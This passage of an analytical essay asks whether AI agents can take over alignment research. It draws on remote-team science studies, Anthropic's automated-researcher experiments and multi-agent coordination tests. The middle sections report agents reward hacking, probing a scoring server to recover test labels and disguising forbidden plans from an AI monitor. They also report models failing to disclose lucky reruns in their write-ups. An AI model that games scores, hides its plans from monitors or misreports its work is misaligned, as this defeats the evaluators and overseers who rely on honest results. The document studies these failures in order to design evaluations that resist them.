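The numbers only partly support this. Writing comes at the end of a project and data analysis is technical, yet remote scientists did less of both. Performing experiments was the only task in which their share did not drop. A task's stage may therefore matter less than how much judgement it takes. Analysing data requires deciding which patterns deserve attention, and writing the paper requires deciding what the results mean.

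The statements also record only what remote members did, which may be less than they were capable of doing. Seniority seems to have affected who got which job. The chance that two remote colleagues conceived research together fell from 33 percent for equally cited pairs to 23 percent for the most unequal pairs, while even a large citation gap hardly mattered among onsite colleagues. Some junior scientists may have had good ideas that their distant senior colleagues never asked for. A team could likewise give an AI agent only routine work out of habit.

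### Did better technology remove the penalty?

Frey had earlier co-written a more optimistic study. In *Disrupting Science* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente analysed almost 13 million teams and found that the disadvantage of distance disappeared after 2010 and may even have reversed.

Their main comparison follows teams with the same members before and after they were split across locations, usually because somebody had moved to another institution. Over the whole period from 1961 to 2020, a split reduced a team's chance of producing disruptive research by 0.6 percentage points, from about 10 percent. But the effect was negative only until 2010. For the 2010s as a whole it was too close to zero to tell its direction, and after 2015 it was positive.

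Chen and colleagues credit tools such as Zoom, Google Drive and Slack, which arrived in the 2010s. In support, they report that splitting up did less harm in countries with more broadband connections, though the statistical evidence is weak. They also found that after 2010, teams benefited when a member moved to a higher-ranked university. They infer that the whole team could now learn from the mover's new colleagues. The new university may also have given the mover more money and equipment, which would have helped even without better video calls. In a summary for VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, they warn against concluding that meeting in person no longer matters.

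The two studies are hard to compare because they define their terms differently. Lin and colleagues counted any paper with a score above zero as disruptive, while Chen and colleagues counted only the top tenth. The first study defined distance by city and the second by institution, so scientists at two universities in Pittsburgh count as an onsite team in the first and a distributed team in the second. The time periods differ too. Lin and colleagues found that the penalty for papers shrank from about 1.3 percentage points before 2000 to 0.8 afterwards, but they treated all the years after 2000 as one period, so their average could hide a reversal in the 2010s. To settle this, someone would need to apply both sets of definitions to the same recent papers.

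Even that might not be enough, because the disruption score is in doubt. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) point out that a paper with more references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them, which tends to lower the paper's score however original it is. Larger teams cite more references, which could explain why they had seemed less disruptive. Huang and Xie devised a score that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. By this measure, larger teams were more disruptive, and it was also much better at identifying Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs.

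Huang and Xie did not compare remote and onsite teams. But neither study of distance adjusted for the number of references, so the same flaw could have created part of the penalty or part of its reversal. The contribution statements do not depend on citations, so they are a better basis for predictions about AI, even though they come from only four journals and rely on scientists' own descriptions of their work.

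### When close coupling helps

Bjørn, Esbensen and colleagues (2014) challenged a different part of the framework in *Does distance still matter?*, which compared four studies of software development spread across countries, including Denmark, India and the Philippines. They agreed with Olson and Olson about common ground and collaboration readiness, but not about coupling. In all four cases, remote colleagues worked together best when their tasks were closely coupled.

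Bjørn (2016), in *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research*, gives a simple explanation: "software developers are lazy". Talking to a remote colleague takes effort, so developers avoid it if they can finish the job alone. On a closely coupled task they have to talk, and they do so often enough to understand each other. Jensen (2014), in *Why Closely Coupled Work Matters in Global Software Development*, studied one such project between Danish and Philippine developers, who chose to work more closely as it went on, which improved coordination and the exchange of knowledge.

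These findings are compatible with much of what Olson and Olson saw. Closely coupled work can be difficult at a distance and still be worth the trouble, especially with better technology than companies had in the 1990s. It can also be unpleasant. In one case Bjørn describes, developers in India stayed at work until ten at night for daily meetings with American clients.

Dividing a job into separate pieces has its own risks, because somebody has to put the pieces back together. *Crisis Readiness* (Caldeira, de Souza and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that large software projects can fail when teams try to combine their pieces without working closely together. Its revision of the framework, based on a survey of people in Brazil who suddenly had to work from home in 2020, no longer requires loose coupling.

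A person supervising an AI agent might put off a conversation with it because setting up the call is tedious, though the agent would not. If a researcher gives an agent a self-contained experiment and checks back a week later, the agent may have spent the week answering a slightly different question. A task that required them to talk every hour would take more of the researcher's time but expose the misunderstanding sooner. Separable tasks should still be the easiest to hand over, provided somebody checks early that the agent has understood them.

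### A prediction for alignment research

This evidence predicts that outside contributors will help most with codified, separable tasks, which often come late in a project, and least with choosing the research question. The table rates some common alignment research tasks by how hard they should be for a contributor without the team's shared background to take over. The ratings are inferences from the studies of human teams.

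| Alignment task | Why it should be easy or hard to hand over | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run an existing evaluation on a new model | The procedure is written down and needs little discussion | Easy |
| Write the code for an experiment that a researcher has specified | The specification supplies most of the background | Easy |
| Prove a theorem from stated assumptions | The assumptions are explicit, and a computer can check the proof | Easy |
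| Search for a training method that improves a given score | Many attempts can run separately, but somebody has to check that the score measures the right thing | Fairly easy |
| Analyse and write up the results | The data are easy to send, but it takes judgement to see which results matter | Moderate |
| Decide whether a strange result is a flaw in the set-up | This often depends on unwritten experience of similar experiments | Hard |
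| Design a test for a kind of failure that nobody has measured | People first have to agree on what would count as that failure | Hard |
| Choose which problem to work on | The task is ambiguous, and the reasons for a good choice are often tacit | Hardest |

A task can be easy to hand over but extremely difficult to do. The full statement of a theorem can fit on one page even if every mathematician who tries to prove it fails, and being able to state problems this completely may be one reason AI has done so well in mathematics. Conversely, an experienced researcher may see in a minute that a result is spurious but struggle to explain how they could tell.

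Most projects include tasks from both ends of the table. In the earlier interpretability example, an agent could easily train a classifier to separate true sentences from false ones. It would be harder to decide whether the classifier had found the model's representation of truth or just a difference in wording. It would be harder still to decide whether the answer would help make a model safer.

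In the studies of human teams, remote scientists contributed to hard tasks as well as easy ones. They helped conceive the research in about half of their remote papers, and the adjusted effect of distance was modest. But they had usually trained in their fields alongside other people, and many could visit their collaborators. An AI agent has had neither advantage, so the difference between easy and hard tasks could be larger for AI than for these scientists.

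## What has AI done for alignment research so far?

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research on their own. Both gave the agents a relatively easy kind of task, finding a training method that improves a given score, and the agents outscored human researchers each time. Agents did much worse when other teams asked them to produce original research that matched recent human papers.

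### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The first experiment, in April, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with a less capable supervisor. People can still check much of what AI systems do, but if systems become far more capable than their trainers, some of the trainers' corrections will be wrong, and a system that simply follows them will learn the mistakes too. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the human trainer and a stronger model in place of the superhuman system. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting many of them wrong, and the stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the intended task despite the errors and becomes more accurate than the weak one.

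Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. They measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

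The ceiling is the accuracy the stronger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent, the student's is 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, then the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, which is a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

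Each agent had its own workspace, where it could think up a method, write the code, train models and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. In development runs, they did better when the team copied all the findings into each workspace than when they had to search for them by keyword. Agents that could browse found results they would not have known to look for.

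The team's small but important contribution was to give each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example carried. Without these directions, nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and their PGR was a little under three times the human PGR. In development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that organised their own work. The self-organised agents often tested an idea with little compute before full training.

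Some of the methods they found are fairly simple. One first trained the stronger model on the half of the examples that the teacher had labelled most confidently, then on the full set in smaller steps. It achieved a PGR of 0.68.

The comparison with the two human authors is uneven. The humans were tuning known methods rather than inventing new ones, and two people can't work close to 800 hours in a week. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and the server scored them on the test data, so their best score will be partly luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had in effect been used to choose between methods. Results on new data therefore give a fairer idea of what the agents had found.

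### Results on new data, and ways to fake them

The team tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding problems, where the models had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They let themselves adjust the settings but not the methods. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human result. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the stronger model's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

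In a trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the agents' methods improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as their most effective method, but according to the technical report it was a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore did not test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the commercial model for its own preferences too crudely, by making it answer with a single letter. They also think the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, which would make other failures of this kind likely.

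The agents also reward hacked, raising the measured score without doing what it was meant to measure. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the stronger model choose that answer. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which doesn't involve learning from a weak teacher.

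Some agents exploited the scoring server to find correct labels. They changed their prediction for one test example, left the rest alone and checked whether the PGR went up or down. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Other agents trained a model many times from different random starting points, kept the version that scored best by luck and used it to train the next generation.

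None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and kept cheating. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. But shortcuts the agents found in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the harder questions the team had set aside for testing, so testing on unfamiliar questions was not enough to expose them.

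This experience led Wen and colleagues to argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. They report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than devising the solutions themselves would have. They give no figures, and the time spent checking should presumably include the time they spent patching the environment.

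### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's second experiment, published in August, was better protected against luck and cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. (Chen Yueh-Han, the first author, is not the Chen who studied split research teams.) The behaviours included sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, and deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false.

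Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Four other agents first surveyed the published research for them. An agent would then choose a method, write it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and submit its code to an AI monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went to a shared forum and leaderboard.

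For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. The geometric mean penalizes uneven results, so an agent could not do well by fixing one narrow version of the problem. For example, closed fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

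The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also behaved better in almost every comparison using Petri, an audit tool in which an AI model invents scenarios and talks with the model being tested. These results are much stronger evidence than April's that the agents had changed how the models behaved and not just raised a score.

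The improvements may have made the models worse at following instructions. Methods had to pass a check for damage to the model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, but the samples were so small that the check could miss a fall of about 11 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single fall was large enough to rule out chance, but a fall in all ten cases looks like a real decline, even though every run used the same 200 prompts. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. This is more accurate than the claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities".

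For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours, and the team then implemented and scored their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

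But the researchers had one attempt each, with no scores to see and no chance to revise, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that had been through the scoring program. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but this is weaker evidence against the human ideas than it seems, because one difficult benchmark is enough to produce a zero. Anthropic's chart for deception, which shows the agents closing 85 percent of the gap and humans 20 percent, is also easy to misread, because the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure reflects the best method from each run. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20 percent. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. Humans would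 choose the benchmarks, agents would search for methods at about $4 an hour in model costs, and humans would refine what the agents find.

The team also compared 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Because all the agents had read the same survey of human research, this shows that an extra idea from an experienced researcher added nothing detectable to the published research, not that human ideas are useless.

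That seems at odds with April, when different starting directions helped a good deal. The problems themselves may explain the difference. Several of the August failures already had a standard published treatment, and on sycophancy 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same one, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If a good approach is in the literature and an agent can refine it dozens of times, a new direction has less to add. In test runs on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, and removing the forum cut it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they call the result suggestive.

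Cheating appeared to be less of a problem than in April. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 percent). In 26 of them, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In the others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer, and a few did more than one of these things. None of the methods the team reported came from a cheating attempt. The rate covers only what the monitor caught, and the monitor depended on agents writing down what they were doing. According to Chen and colleagues, these agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

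Finally, the team ran a test closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples. This is a large improvement on the failed trial in April, but the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, and the final result was also measured with Petri. The two figures may be close partly because the agent's model was selected for doing well on that audit and the released model was not.

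Both experiments come from the company that sells the agents, although it has published the code so that others can repeat them. Both are limited to problems for which somebody had already defined a score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear scoring rule and which humans judge with systematic errors.

### Original research without a ready-made answer

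The same model did far worse when it had to decide for itself how to answer a research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference. The papers were not yet public, so the model could not look up the answers. The original authors graded what it wrote. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments.

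One question, at least loosely about alignment, was how language models' personas (the characters they adopt and the traits they display) are structured and how far people can control them. Two of that paper's authors, at the UK AI Security Institute, helped set up the test and review the agent's paper. The other question, from general machine learning, was how to detect when a model for spreadsheet-like tables is given data that no longer resemble its training data.

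The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents did not get stuck. However, the authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents struggled mostly with deciding what to try and when to stop. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents began with ideas similar to the human authors' but dropped them after weak tests on small data sets. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later criticized, but listed serious and trivial ones together. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than redesigning the experiments.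 Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written both, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They found no significant reward hacking, perhaps because there was no automatic score to raise.

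A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that agents don't always succeed when they have a score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a new way of training language models, a general AI research task not specific to alignment. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat and a score to measure success. The standard for comparison was a technique from a recent human paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

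GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain when adjusted for how much it slowed training, or 35 percent on a generous reading. The model seems to have copied older methods to get this result. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran near-identical training to get lucky results and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique did better but still did not match it.

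So a score was not enough. One difference is that agents could test methods more quickly in Anthropic's experiments. In August an agent could test a method in half an hour and try again, and five agents produced about 150 scored methods for a single failure. Epoch also set a harder standard by choosing a technique that had already proved good enough to publish, whereas Anthropic's agents competed with methods that two people had tuned for a week or with untested proposals. Tasks of the form "search for a training method that improves a given score" may therefore vary widely in difficulty, and the earlier rating of "fairly easy" fits only those with quick tests and weaker competition.

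| Test | Field | Did the agents have a score to raise? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, weak teacher | Alignment | Yes | Far above the human baseline, with mixed results on new data |
| Chen and colleagues, ten failures | Alignment | Yes | Above the best human ideas on all seven failures compared |
| Kirgis and colleagues, personas | Partly alignment | No | Rejected, 2 out of 6 |
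| Kirgis and colleagues, tables | General AI research | No | Rejected, 1 out of 6 |
| Owen and Bye, new training method | General AI research | Yes | At best 15 percent of the human technique's gain |

Agents have done no better when they could also choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent picked its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions, so the ratings are uncertain.

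Stronger models have come out since most of these tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, which is research about AI rather than alignment research. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents had.

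### Do researchers work faster with AI?

AI can also speed up human-led research by helping people write code, fix errors and look after experiments. It is surprisingly hard to tell how much time this saves.

The best-known attempt to measure how much AI speeds up work is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

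METR began a second trial later that year, with better tools. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no change. By then many developers did not want to work without AI and were withholding tasks they expected it to help with. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit. METR decided it needed a different design.

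The companies' own reports from 2026 mostly measure activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI says its findings fit many staff members' impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but it expects overall progress to be slower than the activity figures suggest.

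Anthropic made a bolder claim in June, when it said that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions" in its research, according to The Decoder. The two companies may not disagree as much as this suggests, because an agent makes many small choices about what to try next, and counting decisions gives each of them the same weight as the choice of a research programme.

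METR has since tried to measure results instead. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the headline estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

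People's estimates of their own speed differ from measured ones for ordinary reasons. Work can feel quicker when it takes less effort, even if it isn't, and someone who remembers the ten minutes an agent took to write a program may forget the afternoon spent finding its mistake. People also tend to compare what they did with AI to doing the same thing by hand. Suppose a researcher gets ten graphs from an agent in one hour, when making them by hand would have taken ten. If the researcher would otherwise have made only the two most useful graphs, in two hours, the real saving is one hour plus the value of the other eight graphs, though it feels like nine hours.

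Measurements can also understate AI's benefit. A trial that times tasks one after another will miss much of the benefit to someone who runs four agents at once, and it can't include projects that nobody would have attempted without AI. Measures of output, like METR's at Anthropic, avoid both problems but make it harder to tell how much of the change AI caused.

None of these productivity figures is specific to alignment. METR's estimate is about how fast models become more capable, and OpenAI's data cover its whole research organisation. An alignment researcher who spends most of the week programming has probably gained about as much as any other programmer. The measured gains in alignment research itself come from Anthropic's two experiments. So far, AI has shown speed there only on scored problems, mainly those where an attempt costs little and takes an hour or two.

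## What does coordination cost, and do teams of AI agents pay it?

Anthropic's alignment experiments used teams of five to nine agents, and a company with enough chips could run thousands. Whether thousands would achieve much more depends on coordination cost, the time and effort spent dividing, synchronising and combining work rather than doing it. Scientists who collaborated across universities often put too little time and effort into coordination, and their projects suffered.

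### Why projects with more universities did worse

In 2005 Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler published a survey of 62 research projects funded by the NSF. Projects that combined more disciplines did about as well as the others, but projects that combined more universities did worse. A biologist and a computer scientist on the same campus have to learn each other's vocabulary, but they can clear up a misunderstanding over lunch. Two biologists at different universities may not discover one for weeks, even though they already share a vocabulary.

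In their next, much larger survey, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied 491 NSF-funded projects and how investigators coordinated them. Projects produced more new knowledge and tools, and trained more students, when investigators coordinated more, especially by dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge to each other. Projects with more universities coordinated less, although they presumably needed to coordinate more. In the statistical analysis, this lack of coordination explained their worse outcomes.

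A survey can't show that more coordination would have rescued the weaker projects, because investigators may stop calling each other when they see a project failing. Universities may also make coordination difficult. In slides for INSciTS, a network for people who study team science, Cummings lists differences that might make it harder, including term dates, teaching loads, promotion rules, ethics reviews and patent agreements.

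Coordination takes more work in larger groups partly because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster than the number of people. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying by n counts every pair twice. Five people make 10 pairs, and twenty make 190. Most pairs never need to talk, and a coordinator can reduce the number further. If nineteen people all report to the twentieth, only 19 links remain, but the twentieth has to keep up with all of them.

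Teams can also reduce coordination by keeping their members' work separate. Balakrishnan, Kiesler and colleagues (2011), in *Research Team Integration*, found that in half of 52 research projects, members worked side by side without integrating their work. For example, a biologist and a statistician might share a grant, meet every spring and publish separately. That works well if their questions are separate, but not if the funder wanted new statistics applied to the biologist's question.

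In the survey of 62 projects, bringing investigators together in person made up for part of the disadvantage of having many universities. The theory from the Science of Collaboratories project recommends a contact person at each site, and the National Research Council's 2015 report urged funders to require a written collaboration plan with each proposal. These measures all take time or money at the start of a project, when most people would rather get on with the research.

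### When collaborators hold different maps

Coordination can also fail because people don't realise that they know different things. Cramton calls this missing common ground "mutual knowledge" in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (2001).

She illustrates the problem with an experiment by the communication theorist Rolv Blakar and his colleagues. They gave two family members each a map of a city. One map had arrows marking a route, and the person holding it had to describe the route so that the other could follow it. Neither knew that the maps differed in ways that made the task impossible. Some people blamed themselves or their partner, and one complained, "You give damned bad explanations!" Others began to wonder whether something was wrong with the maps, which was the only way to find out what had happened.

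Scientists at two universities can be in the same position if, for example, one group has corrected a data file and the other still uses the old version. Cramton studied thirteen teams whose members worked in different places and found five problems. People failed to pass on or remember facts about each other's circumstances. Some received information that others did not, and some received it later than others. They could not tell which part of a message the sender thought important. They also did not know how to interpret silence, because a colleague who does not reply may agree, object, be on holiday or never have received the question.

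Even groups in one room tend to discuss what everybody already knows. Cramton cites research that explains this by probability. Suppose each of four people has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30 percent chance of coming up, but a fact all four know has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). This can lead the group to the wrong decision when the shared facts favour one option and the facts that individuals hold separately favour another, which psychologists call a hidden profile.

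Three experiments found that groups talking by computer exchanged less of their information than groups meeting in person, and that their discussions favoured facts every member already had. Those groups had little time. In a later study, dispersed groups had three weeks rather than 25 minutes, and the difference between them and in-person groups was too small to rule out chance.

### How teams of agents compare with single agents

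AI agents avoid some of these coordination problems. They have no term dates or travel budgets, they write quickly, and a program can copy everything one agent has written into another's working memory. But each agent acts on the text in its own working memory, and in a team these texts soon differ. Somebody has to decide what to pass on, and summaries leave things out.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teams of AI agents are worth the coordination they require. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers together. In the second, they debated as equals. In the third, they reported to a lead agent, and in the fourth, they had a lead but also discussed some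 of the work directly with each other. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

The results depended heavily on the task. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team scored relative to a single agent on five of the six sets. On the sixth, command-line work, independent agents scored 2 percent higher than a single agent, and teams with a lead agent scored 19 percent lower.

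| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory documents while others looked into other parts of the question. But in Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved six blocks into place. A team with a lead assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages about the other two.

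Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than 45 percent of the tasks. If that still holds, teams should help on fewer tasks as models improve. But the strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may also be better at working together.

The equal-budget comparison shows that teams often waste computing power, but it does not account for speed, and a laboratory may accept some waste to finish sooner. A team that uses three times as much computing power and takes a tenth of the time could be worthwhile for alignment researchers if they are trying to keep up with rapidly improving AI.

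Agents did badly in a different way when each of them served a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) invented a laboratory in which 4 to 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight. The jobs shared a budget for AI use that was too small to finish them all. When one agent running Claude Opus 5 handled everybody's jobs, it achieved 64 percent of the value of a perfect plan. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent, the agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they couldn't.

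Many of the agents did nothing, especially in large teams. The share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of sixteen. No agent had the job of deciding whose work mattered most. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not.

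They ran a similar test in a fictional clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar. In one version, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent ended up with all the necessary facts, so missing information was not the main problem. Across the whole clinic test, letting Opus 5 agents message each other lowered their success rate from 81 to 70 percent. With or without messaging, they could read shared notes about each patient. The rate rose to 95 percent, above the 84 percent that a single agent achieved, when the agents had written instructions to book a same-day visit, act on what other callers said and finish the booking before ending the call.

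This is close to what Cummings and Kiesler found. The projects they studied did worse when they spanned several institutions, but not when they spanned several disciplines. Agents with different users are more like scientists from different universities than like members of one laboratory. The remedies are also similar, and involve either appointing a coordinator or writing down who does what.

Agents with a common goal can still coordinate badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of four agents on hidden profiles, where the whole group knows some of the facts and only individual members know others. Each group had to choose between two options in a hiring or investment decision. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5, the most successful model, chose correctly in about 85 percent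 of cases, but groups running the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent. That is worse than tossing a coin, because the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Distance, typing speed and tiredness can't explain these failures. The agents either failed to bring up the decisive facts or gave in once the group seemed to agree.

The same researchers told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game over twelve hours. Agents running older models edited the same files, produced conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files, rather like the research projects that worked side by side. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined most of their changes. Even so, all the games were bad. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference,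 perhaps because a lead can't rank jobs without knowing which ones would improve the game.

A search for security flaws went much better. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source programs, and asked them to check each other's findings. The agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code had found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so both were worth doing. The team was free to search wherever finds seemed likely, and one agent's failure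 to spot a flaw did not spoil another agent's work.

### Why agent teams succeeded at large proofs

Some of the largest successes of agent teams are proofs, even though proofs look poorly suited to teams. Agents have so far done worst on tasks where each step depends on the last, and in a long proof one wrong step ruins everything after it.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. To formalise it, the agents rewrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They took 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that an earlier project to formalise a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze took roughly eighteen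 months of community effort.

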